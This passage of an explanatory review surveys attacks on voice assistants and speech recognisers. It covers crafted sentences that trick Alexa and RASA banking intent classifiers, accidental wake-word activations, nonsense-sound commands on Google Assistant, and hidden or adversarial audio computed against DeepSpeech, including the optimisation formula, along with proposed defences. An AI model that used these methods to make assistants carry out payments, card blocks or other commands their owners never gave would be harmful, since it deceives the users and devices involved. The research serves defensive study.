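"Ice-cream" has nothing to do with bank balances, so the rest of that sentence must have been enough for the skill to treat it as a balance request. "Dough" is a poor test because it is also slang for money, and the skill may have interpreted it correctly. Bispham left out words with such double meanings in her later experiments.

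The currant sentence was accepted only after two errors. The recogniser wrote "current" for "currant", and the classifier then accepted "what is a current" as a request for a balance although the word "balance" was missing. The recogniser made no such error in the question about the relay, a piece of electrical equipment. That question has "what is", "current" and "balance" in the same order as the sample, and this apparently outweighed "three phase", "protection" and "relay", the words a person would use to recognise the subject.

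The next two sentences are statements, so they cannot have been accepted because they looked like a question or an order. "Spent" probably triggered the list of transactions, and "clear" and "account" the bill payment, with the classifier giving little weight to "didn't". Bispham concludes that either the words or the form of a sentence can be enough to trigger a command. The evidence for words alone is slightly weaker than this suggests, because "I have spent my life doing this" also shares "I", "have" and "this" with its sample.

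"The bill was passed" shares only "bill" with "Pay my bill" and has a different form, so its rejection is easy to understand. The rejection of "I lost my balance on the bank" is harder to explain, because the sentence contains both of the important words in "What is my bank balance". The word "lost" or the changed order may have lowered the classifier's confidence, but "She didn't clear off on my account" had similar differences and was accepted. Eight sentences are too few to tell these possibilities apart. The study also doesn't report how many sentences the researchers tried, so six acceptances out of eight is not a success rate.

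Target Bank was also easy to mislead, since its classifier had only eight training samples per action. A real bank would use far more, as Capital One did.

### A second skill and a second classifier

For a pilot experiment, Bispham built a larger banking skill, Target Two, and a similar bot with RASA NLU, an open-source library for making intent classifiers. Both could also reset a forgotten password and block a lost card. She trained them on the same 30 sample utterances for each of the three original actions and 15 for each of the new ones. Target Two had Amazon's fallback setting. The RASA bot instead had an extra "nonsense" category, trained on many unrelated fragments such as "the bagel place that is the most was that is".

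She typed the sentences this time and avoided homophones with different spellings, so the recogniser could not cause any errors. Both systems correctly handled five genuine commands that were not in their training data. They also rejected five harmless irrelevant sentences, but all five were variations on "I'll be back", so this was a fairly weak test of how they handled irrelevant speech.

| Genuine command | Crafted sentence | Method | RASA bot | Alexa skill |
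|---|---|---|---|---|
| tell me the current balance | tell me the correct balance | Substitution | Accepted | Accepted |
| show me all my transactions | show me all my mistakes | Substitution | Rejected | Wrong action (balance) |
| pay a bill for electricity | received a bill for electricity | Substitution | Rejected | Accepted |
| can't recall my password | can't recall my postcode | Substitution | Rejected | Rejected |
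| think my card is stolen | think my car is stolen | Substitution | Rejected | Rejected |
| tell me the current balance | I kept my balance in the current | Transplant | Accepted | Accepted |
| show me all my transactions | the transactions were for show | Transplant | Rejected | Accepted |
| pay a bill for electricity | bill of an anchor | Transplant | Rejected | Accepted |
| can't recall my password | we can't recall our product | Transplant | Rejected | Rejected |
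| think my card is stolen | your card is an ace | Transplant | Accepted | Accepted |

Word transplant triggered the intended action four times out of five on the Alexa skill and twice on the RASA bot. Word substitution triggered it twice on the Alexa skill and once on the RASA bot. The one substitution success on the RASA bot hardly counts, since most people would take "tell me the correct balance" as a request for a balance.

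Both systems rejected "Think my car is stolen", which differs from the genuine command by one letter, but accepted "Your card is an ace", which shares little with the command except the word "card" (last row of each method). They seem to have relied mostly on that word, perhaps because it appeared in nearly every sample for that action. They may have relied on "password" in the same way, as neither accepted a sentence without it. In Target Bank, by contrast, the skill did not need the word "money" to give a balance. A classifier can evidently rely on a word for one action and on the sentence form for another, depending on its samples.

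### Fifteen successes on the live Alexa

A commercial assistant learns from far more data than either of these systems, so Bispham's main experiment tested Alexa on an Echo Dot speaker. She could not target a real bank, so she used 21 "Easter eggs" as stand-ins for banking commands. Easter eggs are joke responses that Amazon's developers had hidden in Alexa. For example, if a user says "open the pod bay door", Alexa apologises to "Dave", as the computer does in the film *2001*.

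Bispham first checked informally that the Easter eggs could be triggered by other wordings, since one that responded only to an exact phrase would have been useless for this purpose. In one trial, she said "buy a coin for a flip", and Alexa added an item to the Amazon shopping basket instead of flipping a coin. Bispham takes this as a warning about assistants that can spend money, but it is a weak example of misunderstanding because "buy a coin" is an order to buy something.

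Ten fluent English speakers then wrote sentences for the 21 commands. They had to change each command's meaning while reusing as many of its content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs) as possible and adding few new ones. Bispham gave them dictionary entries for unusual word senses, such as "hobby" meaning a kind of falcon, and offered Amazon vouchers for the highest scores. She tested all the sentences aloud with the same voice, about two feet from the Alexa speaker, and discarded results where Alexa had misrecognized a content word.

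Of the 147 remaining sentences, 15 (about one in ten) triggered the joke, covering 12 of the 21 commands. "It may force me to be with you" got the response to "may the Force be with you", and "open the door, there's a pod in the bay" got the apology to Dave. The writers were trying to fool Alexa, so this rate doesn't indicate how often ordinary conversation would trigger the jokes by accident.

| | 15 successes | 132 failures |
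|---|---|---|
| Reused every content word and added none | 10 (66.7%) | 30 (22.7%) |
| Average share of the command's content words reused | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Average share of the new sentence's content words that were additions | about 10% | 29.8% |
| Kept the sentence form | 5 (33.3%) | 43 (32.6%) |
| Kept the word order | 9 (60.0%) | 82 (62.1%) |

(For additions among the successes, Bispham's summary gives 0.1 per cent, but her figures for the individual sentences average about 10.)

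A quarter of the 40 sentences that reused every content word and added none succeeded, compared with 5 of the other 107. The successful sentences reused 98.3 per cent of the original words and the failures 90.0 per cent, a modest gap, although Bispham says the failures reused far fewer. The two groups differed more in the words people added. Each extra word gives a classifier some evidence of a different subject, and Alexa seems to have used that evidence better than Target Bank did with the protection relay.

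Sentence form and word order made almost no difference. This doesn't contradict the ice-cream result, because the main experiment used only word transplants, none of which was designed to keep a command's form while replacing its important words.

Some of the 15 are also more closely related to the command than they should be. "Is low-fat cake a lie?" is still a question about whether a cake is a lie. Three of the successes rearranged "rock paper scissors", one as "paper-scissors rock!", and a listener might well guess the game. Bispham did not formally test what people understood, a limitation she acknowledges. The claim that a person would hear something entirely different is therefore based on her own judgement, and it is much more convincing for some sentences than for others.

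Alexa responded to most of the unsuccessful sentences with silence or said it did not understand. A few were near misses. Alexa answered "let the cake lie" by saying that cakes are not lies, and "How much coin does a flip cost" by apologizing for not knowing the price of a protein. Sometimes Alexa got the meaning right. When one participant turned "where are my keys" into "what is key lime pie?", Alexa gave information about key lime pie. Bispham counts such cases as failures because the attack did not work, but they also show Alexa choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word.

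### Two explanations

Bispham's first explanation is that these systems were weak at word-sense disambiguation, or working out a word's meaning from its context. The older technique of giving each word a single position in a mathematical space shows how this error can happen. "Balance" has the same position in "I kept my balance in the current" as in a request to a bank. The classifier therefore has to tell the two senses apart by the surrounding words, and it had learned from only a few dozen sentences.

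Her second explanation is that designers assume a cooperative speaker. People who open a banking skill nearly always want to do some banking, so a classifier that relies only on the word "balance" will usually be right. Google's guidelines for developers even recommended the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. These rules describe how people speak when they are trying to be understood, but an attacker has no reason to follow them.

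Bispham regards the two explanations as connected. No classifier of the time could interpret everything a person might say, so designers had to assume that whatever reached a skill was relevant to it. The ice-cream sentence suggests that this assumption was the deeper problem. "Ice-cream" is not ambiguous there, so better disambiguation would not necessarily have helped. The skill needed a way to recognise that the question was unrelated to banking.

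Examples of irrelevant speech, like those in the RASA bot's nonsense category, can help a bot reject unrelated sentences, but no developer can collect examples of everything a bank's customers might say about other subjects. A higher confidence threshold would stop more of the crafted sentences but would also reject some genuine requests.

People nearby may not notice the attack because they understand language so well. Bispham cites the psychologist George Miller, who observed in 1995 that people who hear "He nailed the board across the window" do not notice that "board" has other meanings. Somebody who hears "your card is an ace" will think of a card game and is unlikely to think of a blocked bank card. If a card were blocked, they would probably blame a fault in the device, which Bispham points out would make the attack easy to deny.

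They might still hear the assistant's reply. An attacker would also have to wake the device and open the bank's skill, and the Target Bank study left out both steps. Saying "Alexa, open Target Bank" would reveal the attack to anyone listening. Bispham expects that attackers could avoid this, since devices sometimes mistake other sounds for their wake word, but she did not combine such a mistake with one of her sentences. The complete attack would need several errors in a row, so its success rate would presumably be lower than that of the last step alone.

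### Checking a command in another language

As a defence, Bispham proposed translating each command and checking whether the assistant still interprets it the same way. She adapted the idea from Navigli and Ponzetto, who used several languages to identify word senses. Two senses of one English word often have different words in another language. German, for example, uses *Guthaben* for the balance of an account and *Gleichgewicht* for physical balance.

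The assistant would classify the original sentence and its translation separately, and carry out the command only if both gave the same action. A genuine request for a balance should pass this check, but "I kept my balance in the current" should fail because its German translation uses *Gleichgewicht* (physical balance) and *Strom* (an electric current or a stream of water), and nothing in it resembles a banking request.

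Bispham had no multilingual assistant to test this on, so she translated commands and crafted sentences into German with Google Translate and counted how many words each pair shared in each language. She assumed that fewer shared words would make the same error less likely. She reports nine pairs, all from word transplants that had fooled at least one of her systems. In seven of them, the German versions shared fewer words than the English ones. "I kept my balance in the current" went from two shared words to none, and the pod bay sentence from four to two.

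Seven out of nine may make the evidence look stronger than it is. Only two of the nine ended up with no shared words, and three others went from three shared words to two. "Your card is an ace" didn't change, because German uses *Karte* for both playing cards and bank cards. Bispham also left out sentences that Google Translate got wrong, which makes the method look better than it is. One of them was "bill of an anchor", where "bill" means the pointed end of an anchor's arm. Google Translate chose *Rechnung*, the German word for an invoice. This was the same mistake the Alexa skill had made, so a check that relied on Google Translate could easily have approved the payment.

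Word substitution poses a different difficulty because "how much ice-cream do I have" keeps its form in many languages. Bispham thought it unlikely that two separately trained classifiers would both accept the same odd word, but she could not test this. She also did not measure how many genuine commands the check would block because of a bad translation. She suggested that the assistant could respond to a suspicious command with a spoken question that a person could answer but a bot could not, so a real customer could override a false alarm. Current language models would probably answer many such questions easily.

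### Classifiers built on large language models

Alexa has changed considerably since these experiments, and Bispham expected individual results to change as Amazon retrained it. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of her tests on a classifier built on a large language model. Such a model uses the whole sentence to interpret "card", so it would probably not associate an ace closely with a stolen bank card. But a developer may instruct it to act as a bank's assistant and choose from a list of banking actions, which could lead it back to the cooperative assumption.

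The closest recent evidence concerns out-of-scope requests, which are ordinary requests that a system was not built to handle. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, a large language model from Anthropic, with RoBERTa, a smaller, older language model that they had trained on labelled examples. They gave Claude only the list of possible actions and the option to answer that none fitted. The test set, CLINC150, has 150 actions and 1,000 out-of-scope requests.

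RoBERTa wrongly accepted 41.9 per cent of the out-of-scope requests and Claude 14.4 per cent. Claude was less accurate on valid requests, at 89.2 per cent against 96.0, so part of its advantage may come from rejecting more requests overall. Rodrigues works at a company that sells voice AI, though the paper also reports a test that Claude clearly lost.

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced the test set in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. Some of these requests were failed attempts by paid workers to write a valid request, and the rest came from prompts based on topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Because none were written to fool a classifier, a system could do well on them and still accept a sentence that someone had built from the classifier's own vocabulary.

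Large models may not always have the advantage. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that they rejected out-of-scope input better when they had fewer valid actions to choose from, and argues that a long list causes them more trouble than it causes smaller models. Claude's result with 150 actions is evidence against this. The data may explain the difference, since some utterances in the 2025 study fitted more than one action.

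Large models are also slow at this. Claude typically took 981 milliseconds per request, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a compromise in which a small classifier passes only the requests it is unsure about to a large model, which then picks one of the classifier's best guesses or rejects them all. This saves time on ordinary requests but relies on the small classifier's confidence. *DROID* (2025), which proposes another way to detect out-of-scope requests, calls confidence-based rules brittle. The toy classifier, for example, was 91 per cent sure that a question about a currant was a request for a balance, so with a cut-off of 70 per cent it would not have passed the question to the large model.

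## Background talk and nonsense words taken for commands

Bispham meant her banking sentences to reach a device, but a device can also act on speech that nobody addressed to it. In May 2018, a woman near Portland, Oregon, learned that her Amazon Echo had recorded a conversation at home and sent it to one of her husband's employees in Seattle. The employee phoned the couple and told them to unplug their devices. Johnson (2018), in *Amazon: Echo device sent conversation to family's contact*, reports that the couple had been discussing hardwood floors.

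### The Oregon recording

*Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation* (Pullen, 2018) quotes Amazon's account, which describes four errors.

| What Alexa was waiting for | What it made of the background talk |
|---|---|
| The wake word | A word that sounded like "Alexa" |
| A command | A request to send a message |
| An answer to "To whom?" | A name in the customer's contact list |
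| An answer to "[contact name], right?" | "Right" |

In a letter to two American senators that July, Amazon (2018) explained that after a device wakes up, its servers re-examine the sound with more computing power and cut off the stream if they cannot confirm the wake word. The first error therefore probably happened twice, with both the device and the servers mistaking something the couple said for the wake word.

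The later steps were probably easier to get wrong than they look. An open-ended command could be almost anything, but the only useful answer to "To whom?" is a name, and the only useful answer to "right?" is yes or no. If Alexa's software favoured likely answers, as such systems commonly do, it could have accepted speech that only vaguely resembled one. At the last step, Alexa may have correctly transcribed a "right" that one person said to another, as people often do, and mistaken it for an answer to its own question. According to Amazon, Alexa asked both questions aloud, but presumably nobody in the house noticed.

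Amazon called such events "exceedingly rare" and knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message. That is a tiny number compared with the billions of times a month customers were talking to Alexa. But it only includes people who found out and complained, and the Oregon couple found out because the recipient phoned them. The errors also weren't independent. Four unrelated errors that each happen once in a hundred times would all coincide once in a hundred million. But after an Echo wakes up by accident, everything it picks up is background talk, which makes each further error more likely.

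The senators, Jeff Flake and Christopher Coons, worried instead that the device had "performed precisely how it was designed", according to GigaLaw's *Senators Question Amazon About Echo-Recording Incident*. Their concern was reasonable, since this could happen without any component breaking down if each one accepted a poor match.

### Why conversation contains so many near matches

A wake word can turn up inside other words or across the boundary between them. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, found that "a lesson" could wake a device listening for "Alexa", and that "a city" could wake one listening for "Hey Siri". Running speech has no gap to match the written space between "a" and "lesson", and most of the sounds match those in "Alexa".

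A person would also know from the rest of the sentence that somebody had said "a lesson" and not "Alexa". The detector in an Echo can't use this context. In a later reply to Senator Coons, Amazon explained that the detector looks for acoustic patterns that match the wake word and does not transcribe the sound held in the device's memory.

Schönherr and colleagues examined the software of a first-generation Echo to see how it decided whether to wake. The detector gave each possible wake word a score between 0 and 1. The device woke if the score was above 0.57. It treated a score between 0.1 and 0.57 as a near miss and sent no audio to Amazon. When the Echo was playing music or handling a call, the threshold for waking fell to 0.43, presumably because the user's voice was harder to pick out. The lower threshold reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances.

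The researchers could predict many of these errors from pronunciation. They counted the sounds that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn a phrase into the wake word, a measure called Levenshtein distance. "Commuter", for example, becomes "computer" by adding a "p" sound. Their predictions improved when they gave some sound changes more weight than others. Using this method with synthetic speech, they found accidental triggers for all 11 smart speakers they tested.

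### How often speakers woke up by accident

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of Netflix programmes, containing more than a million words, to seven smart speakers. They did this twice in the United States and twice in Britain, and detected activations using cameras, network traffic and the companies' logs. They then checked the subtitles for the wake word.

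The worst rates were 0.95 accidental activations an hour and 1.43 per 10,000 words. A device with the second rate correctly ignores more than 99.98 per cent of words. That would be excellent for most classifiers, but the device still activates by accident quite often because people on television say nearly 8,000 words an hour.

Most activations were short, but on some devices one in ten lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to capture a sensitive part of a conversation. Dubois and colleagues also found little overlap between the American and British results. The companies may have used different detectors in the two countries, or the acoustics of the test sites may have affected the results.

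Schönherr and colleagues used a similar set-up in a soundproof chamber, with light sensors taped to the speakers' indicator lights. To test seven English wake words or phrases, they played 13 days of English audio: television series, news, read speech and 24 hours of real dinner parties.

| Wake word or phrase | Accidental triggers in 13 days of audio | Of these, during the dinner parties |
|---|---|---|
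| Cortana | 198 | 1 |
| Alexa | 100 | 1 |
| Computer | 80 | 3 |
| Amazon | 67 | 10 |
| Echo | 43 | 0 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 1 |

The two-word phrases did best, perhaps because a longer phrase gives the detector more sounds to check. Length isn't the only factor, though, since the short word "Echo" caused fewer errors than "Alexa" or "Computer". Language mattered too. "Computer" had nine accidental triggers during the English version of the sitcom *Modern Family* and one during the German dub of the same episodes.

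The dinner parties are the closest of these recordings to what a smart speaker would pick up in a home, and they produced few triggers for most wake words. The researchers attribute this to the smaller amount of talking. However, nearly a third of the triggers for Google's phrase came from this one day, so a ranking of wake words based on television may not hold for dinner conversation.

Dubois and colleagues found that most of the activations in their first two rounds were not repeatable. Schönherr and colleagues report that about three-quarters of the triggers on Amazon and Google speakers worked at least four times in ten, but they had first replayed every suspected trigger ten times and left out those that never worked again. The two studies therefore do not necessarily disagree about whether the errors recur.

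The second check on the companies' servers caught about half of the accidental triggers, depending on the wake word. Microsoft's let through only 8 of Cortana's 197 outside the dinner parties. The researchers inferred the servers' decisions mostly from how long a device's light stayed on. An Echo uploaded at least a second or two of sound even when the servers rejected a trigger, and the upload could easily last ten seconds or more when they accepted it.

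Amazon had a separate defence against television advertisements. It stored acoustic fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of particular recordings, and checked audio against them before an Echo started streaming. This can stop a known advertisement from waking thousands of devices, but it cannot help with private conversations, because nobody has fingerprinted them in advance.

Both studies tested devices from around 2020, and the companies have had years to retrain their detectors, so the counts are historical. In 2019, the press reported that companies were having people listen to and transcribe some of the recordings made by their voice assistants, and several companies suspended the practice after an outcry. Users of Siri and Google Assistant brought class actions over accidental recordings. Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle its case, *Lopez v. Apple*, in a deal made public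 in January 2025, and Google agreed to pay $68 million in January 2026. Both companies denied wrongdoing. Neither case reached a trial verdict, so they leave open how far a company is liable when a detector simply makes a mistake.

### Nonsense words on Google Assistant

In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018) tested whether meaningless sounds could trigger a command. They first spoke a nonsense three-word phrase to the assistant three times. It transcribed the phrase as "bedtime song", then "who text Rob", then "blue tux prom".

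The recogniser picks the most probable word sequence for a sound, which helps to explain these results. It chooses only among sequences of real words and has no option to label a sound as nonsense. Google Assistant could report that it had not understood, but any transcript it produced consisted of real words. Once it had taken one nonsense word for "turn", its language model favoured "on" or "off" as the next word.

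The researchers chose six short commands, such as turning on a light or asking for the user's name. They generated nonsense words that rhymed with the words in the commands and in "Hey Google", discarded any that matched a real English word, and had a speech synthesiser read out random combinations. They fed the recordings to the assistant as audio files and tested the wake phrase and the commands separately. In her thesis, Bispham reports that about 200 tests yielded 15 sounds accepted as the wake phrase (roughly 7.5 per cent), and about 2,000 tests yielded 15 accepted as commands (roughly 0.75 per cent), none of them as "who am I".

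The assistant's provisional transcripts suggest how this happened. For one recording, it wrote "some months cause pain", changed this to "what's my car's paint" and settled on "what's my name", a question people often ask an assistant. A recording could also trigger a command when the transcript had the wrong words. One transcribed as "turn right to Red" still turned the light red, so in that case the intent classifier had interpreted the recogniser's faulty transcript as a command.

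An attacker in a room would have to play the sounds through the air. The researchers played all 225 pairings of the 15 wake sounds with the 15 commands from a phone to a microphone. Only four worked, and not reliably when replayed. All four contained the same wake sound, and three triggered the same command.

This large drop does not show how much playing the sounds through the air protects the recogniser, because the researchers also changed the speech synthesiser between the two tests. A sound that fooled the recogniser in one artificial voice might have failed in the other even if it had been fed in directly as an audio file.

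To test whether people nearby would have recognised the commands, the researchers played 12 of the successful recordings to native English speakers online. Of the 17 with valid results (the thesis gives 19), three recognised "turn on light". Nobody recognised "Hey Google" or any of the other commands, and eight heard no meaning in any of the recordings.

Some listeners, like the assistant, heard words that were not there. One heard "smoking cause pain", quite possibly in the recording that the assistant provisionally transcribed as "some months cause pain". Others wrote down nonsense syllables, which the assistant never did. People evidently also try to fit words to odd sounds, but they can give up and report that the sounds mean nothing.

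Bispham repeated the file tests six months later. Eight of the 15 wake sounds and eight of the 15 commands had stopped working, but 40 recordings that had originally failed as commands now succeeded, 24 of them for "who am I". A company that had blocked only the recordings that worked in the first tests would have missed all 40. Google had evidently changed its recogniser, which removed some errors and introduced others.

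Bispham's larger follow-up experiment had far higher success rates when the recordings were submitted as files. For five of the six commands, between 12 and 64 per cent of the recordings made entirely of nonsense words worked, and none worked for the sixth. But she had built these from partly altered phrases that the recogniser had already accepted, so the rates don't show how often nonsense works in general. When recordings were played through the air, 4 of 40 worked, and all four contained some real words. The five recordings made entirely of nonsense words failed, although one activated the assistant.

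Bispham considers two of the four successes fully covert, because none of the six listeners to each one understood the whole command. This seems generous, since at least half of them understood part of it, and hearing part of a command from an unknown voice might make somebody suspicious. The experiments are good evidence that the recogniser could not identify nonsense, but weaker evidence that an attacker could have relied on this in a real room.

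### Words invented from silence and noise

A recogniser can also produce words when nobody has spoken. If a recording contains only a hum, it fits every sentence about equally badly, so the output depends almost entirely on the language model, which assigns common phrases a higher probability.

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, doesn't have a separate language model, but it can make a similar error. It writes a transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from the sound and from what it has already written. When the sound contains little information, Whisper can rely mostly on the text so far and may write a fluent sentence that nobody said.

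In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues looked for invented sentences in transcripts of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences with no basis in the recording. The researchers judged 38 per cent of these inventions harmful, for example because they added violence or false claims about people. Inventions were more common for speakers with long pauses, which are typical of aphasia, so the risk is above the 1 per cent average for people who already have difficulty making themselves understood.

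Inventing a sentence is a different kind of error from writing "leaks" for "leeks". A reader who finds "leaks" on a shopping list can guess what happened, but an invented sentence may fit the rest of the transcript, so that the reader can detect it only by checking the recording.

Research from 2025 suggests that much of the problem is concentrated in a few phrases and a few parts of the model. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that certain phrases recur when Whisper processes sounds other than speech, and proposed removing them from transcripts afterwards. However, people sometimes say those phrases, so this could also remove real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) found that three of the 20 attention heads in the part of the model that writes the text accounted for more than three-quarters of the cases where it invented text from a set of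 city noises. Attention heads determine which earlier information the model uses. Retraining these three on recordings without speech reduced such cases by over 80 per cent and barely affected accuracy on read speech.

Wake-word detectors are less prone to this. They can classify a noise as "anything else" and stay silent, whereas a system trained mainly to write transcripts needs to learn when to write nothing. Schönherr and colleagues played about six hours of environmental noise to their smart speakers without a single accidental activation, though a ringing phone and a car horn in television programmes each woke an Echo.

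### FlexSR as a second check

Bispham proposed defending against nonsense commands with a second recogniser, FlexSR, which was developed from linguistic research. FlexSR describes every sound by 18 features linked to how the mouth and throat produce speech, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, instead of learning from large amounts of recorded speech. It also draws on a theory of which features a speaker can vary without making a word unrecognisable, so in principle it can accept an unusual pronunciation and still reject a different word.

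The main recogniser would write the transcript as usual, and FlexSR would then check whether the sound was a plausible human pronunciation of those words. FlexSR has no language model, so a mistake about the first word cannot make the next word seem more likely.

Bispham tried this with a version of FlexSR made for language learners, which compares a spoken word with the one the learner is supposed to say. A native English speaker read out 14 words from the Google Assistant commands, and a synthesiser produced three rhyming nonsense words for each. FlexSR accepted only 6 of the 42 nonsense words, but it also flagged faults in 7 of the 14 real ones.

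Extra sounds were a more telling fault. FlexSR detected a sound that did not belong in the word in seven of the nonsense words and none of the real ones. The second row of the table shows her results under a looser rule, which rejects a word only for this fault.

| Reason for rejecting a word | Nonsense words accepted (of 42) | Real words rejected (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Any fault in pronunciation | 6 | 7 |
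| An extra sound only | 35 | 0 |

Neither rule would be much use in an assistant. The strict rule rejected the real word "hey", so if every word had to pass, it would block every command beginning with "Hey Google". The looser rule would let most of the nonsense through. Bispham suggests that a version built for security could do better, because a language tutor is supposed to correct even pronunciations that anyone would understand.

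She also tested FlexSR on five of the commands that Carlini and colleagues had distorted to sound like noise. It accepted none of them, but it also rejected three of the five when a person spoke them normally. For four of the commands, the distorted version either had more faults than the spoken one or did not register as speech, so a limit on the number of faults might separate most attacks from genuine commands. For the fifth, "OK Google", FlexSR found one fault in each version.

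The nonsense test also has a flaw that could make FlexSR look better than it is. All the real words came from a person and all the nonsense words from a synthesiser, so FlexSR may have been reacting partly to the artificial voice. A fairer test would have each speaker read both lists and would include speakers with different accents.

Even a perfect version of FlexSR would verify only that somebody had said the words. If one of the couple in Oregon really did say "right", FlexSR would have accepted it.

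## Recordings altered so that people and machines hear different words

Adversarial audio is a recording that someone has altered, using a computed change, so that a speech recogniser transcribes words that sound nothing like what a person hears. The person hears a different sentence clearly, or hears only noise. Homophones such as "leeks" and "leaks" are different because people can't tell them apart without context either. When "a lesson" wakes a device listening for "Alexa", anyone who says the two aloud can hear why. With a computed change, there is usually nothing to hear that would explain the error.

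### Commands that sounded like noise

Early recordings of this kind were easy to notice. In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues looked for sounds that a phone would accept as a command but its owner would take for noise. The title is a phrase that Google's assistant of the time often transcribed as "OK Google". Recognisers of that period first reduced each short slice of sound to a few numbers that roughly describe how its energy is spread across low and high frequencies, and discarded the rest. The researchers distorted commands in ways that kept these numbers nearly the same but removed much of the other information in the sound.

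Researchers played distorted versions of five commands to an Android phone about 30 centimetres from the speakers, and all five worked. They had picked these versions from hundreds of candidates, so the result does not show how often such distortions succeed. They also paid people online to transcribe the recordings. More than 95 per cent transcribed the normal "OK Google" perfectly, but the typical transcript of the distorted version was completely wrong, with answers such as "cookie coo coo" and "ok cocoa".

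Listeners did better with the longer commands, probably because the words they caught helped them guess the rest. More of them recognised a command to open Facebook than one to open xkcd, a much less visited website. Vaidya and colleagues suggest that Facebook's popularity explains the difference. If so, the listeners were relying on expectations much as a recogniser relies on its language model.

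A year later, in *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues tested the same kind of distortion from three metres away, with recorded background noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. The distorted commands that Bispham later played to FlexSR came from this work. The table shows how often two phones recognised each command and how often paid listeners understood it.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | Listeners, normal | Listeners, distorted |
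|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK Google | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| Turn on airplane mode | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| Call 911 | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |
| All three | 85% | 60% | 81% | 41% |

The distorted "Call 911" failed as an attack because more people understood it than the normal version. The researchers had thought it was unintelligible. They say they may have misjudged it because they already knew what it said, and that Americans may quickly recognise such a familiar phrase. When this command is excluded, listeners understood about 24 per cent of the distorted recordings and the phones recognised 70 per cent.

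In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew everything about the recogniser, an open-source program called CMU Sphinx. They played one distorted command 100 times, and Sphinx transcribed it correctly 82 times. Listeners made 377 attempts to transcribe commands distorted this way, and only one attempt had the right meaning, compared with 74 per cent of attempts for normal speech. When the researchers placed a distorted command between two ordinary sentences, only 24 per cent of listeners tried to write it down.

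Timing partly explains this, because Sphinx's transcript depended very little on how long each speech sound lasted, whereas people find speech hard to follow when the sounds are far too short. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The loudspeaker was half a metre from the microphone in a room with almost no background noise, and the command had taken 32 hours to compute.

### A clear sentence with a different transcript

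In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered ordinary recordings so slightly that the original sentence remained clear to listeners, but DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, transcribed a different sentence that the researchers had chosen. Listeners therefore had much less reason for suspicion than a burst of odd noise might give them.

Write x for the original recording, which is a long list of numbers, δ (delta) for the change added to it, and t for the target transcript. The researchers looked for the δ that minimises

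size of δ + c × [−log P(t | x + δ)].

The first term keeps the change quiet. The second is a penalty that grows as the target transcript becomes less probable. It is the same kind of quantity as surprisal, applied to a whole transcript given the sound. If DeepSpeech gives the target a probability of one in a million, the penalty is 13.8 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 90 per cent, it is 0.1. The constant c sets how much extra distortion to accept to make the target more probable.

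The formula reverses the recogniser's usual task. The words are given, and the attacker searches for a sound close to the original that makes them the most probable transcription.

This search is feasible because of how DeepSpeech calculates P(t | sound). Fifty times a second, it assigns a probability to each letter, to a space and to a blank. To turn a string of symbols into text, it merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "aab--b" (with dashes for blanks) becomes "abb". Many different strings produce the same text, and the probability of the text is the sum of their probabilities. The calculation has no sudden jumps, so anyone who has a copy of the network can work out how a slight change at any point in the recording would raise or lower the probability of the target.

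Carlini and Wagner chose ten wrong target transcripts for each of 100 speech recordings. Their altered recordings produced the exact target transcript in all 1,000 cases. They also tried other starting sounds and targets. The table compares the loudest point of the change with the loudest point of the original.

| Task | Change, in decibels | As a fraction of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Speech transcribed as another sentence | −31 on average | about 1/35 |
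| Classical music transcribed as a sentence | −20 on average | 1/10 |
| Text at the maximum rate, 50 characters a second | −18 on average | about 1/8 |
| Speech transcribed as nothing | below −45 | less than 1/175 |

Making DeepSpeech ignore speech took the smallest change. The researchers think this partly explains why long recordings were easier to convert than short ones. A long recording already contains many of the sounds the target needs, so the change can suppress the others, whereas in a short one it has to create the missing sounds.

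The paper compares −31 decibels to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. It invites readers to listen to the results but includes no formal listening test. The size of the change varied widely between recordings. At the loud end of the range, −15 decibels, the peak of the change was nearly a fifth of the original recording's, which many people would probably notice.

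The attack required complete knowledge of the recogniser, which nobody outside the company has for most commercial products. It also worked only when the researchers fed the file directly to DeepSpeech. When they played the recordings through a loudspeaker and picked them up with a microphone, DeepSpeech no longer produced the target transcript, so Carlini and Wagner describe the practical threat as limited. Random noise too faint to disturb the transcript of a normal recording also broke the effect. They could make versions that survived such noise or MP3 compression, but the changes to the audio had to be 10 to 15 decibels louder. They expected later researchers to solve the loudspeaker problem, as had already happened with altered images.

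### Changing how a sentence is spoken

Added noise leaves traces that people and software can detect. *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023), short for "semantically meaningful adversarial audio attack", instead alters properties of the speech itself, such as its prosody (rhythm, stress and intonation). The altered recording still sounds like a person saying the original words.

They tested five transcription systems and two speaker-recognition systems, which identify who is talking, without using knowledge of the systems' inner workings. According to the paper's abstract, the recordings could evade the best defences of the time, and listeners found them more natural than recordings altered with noise.

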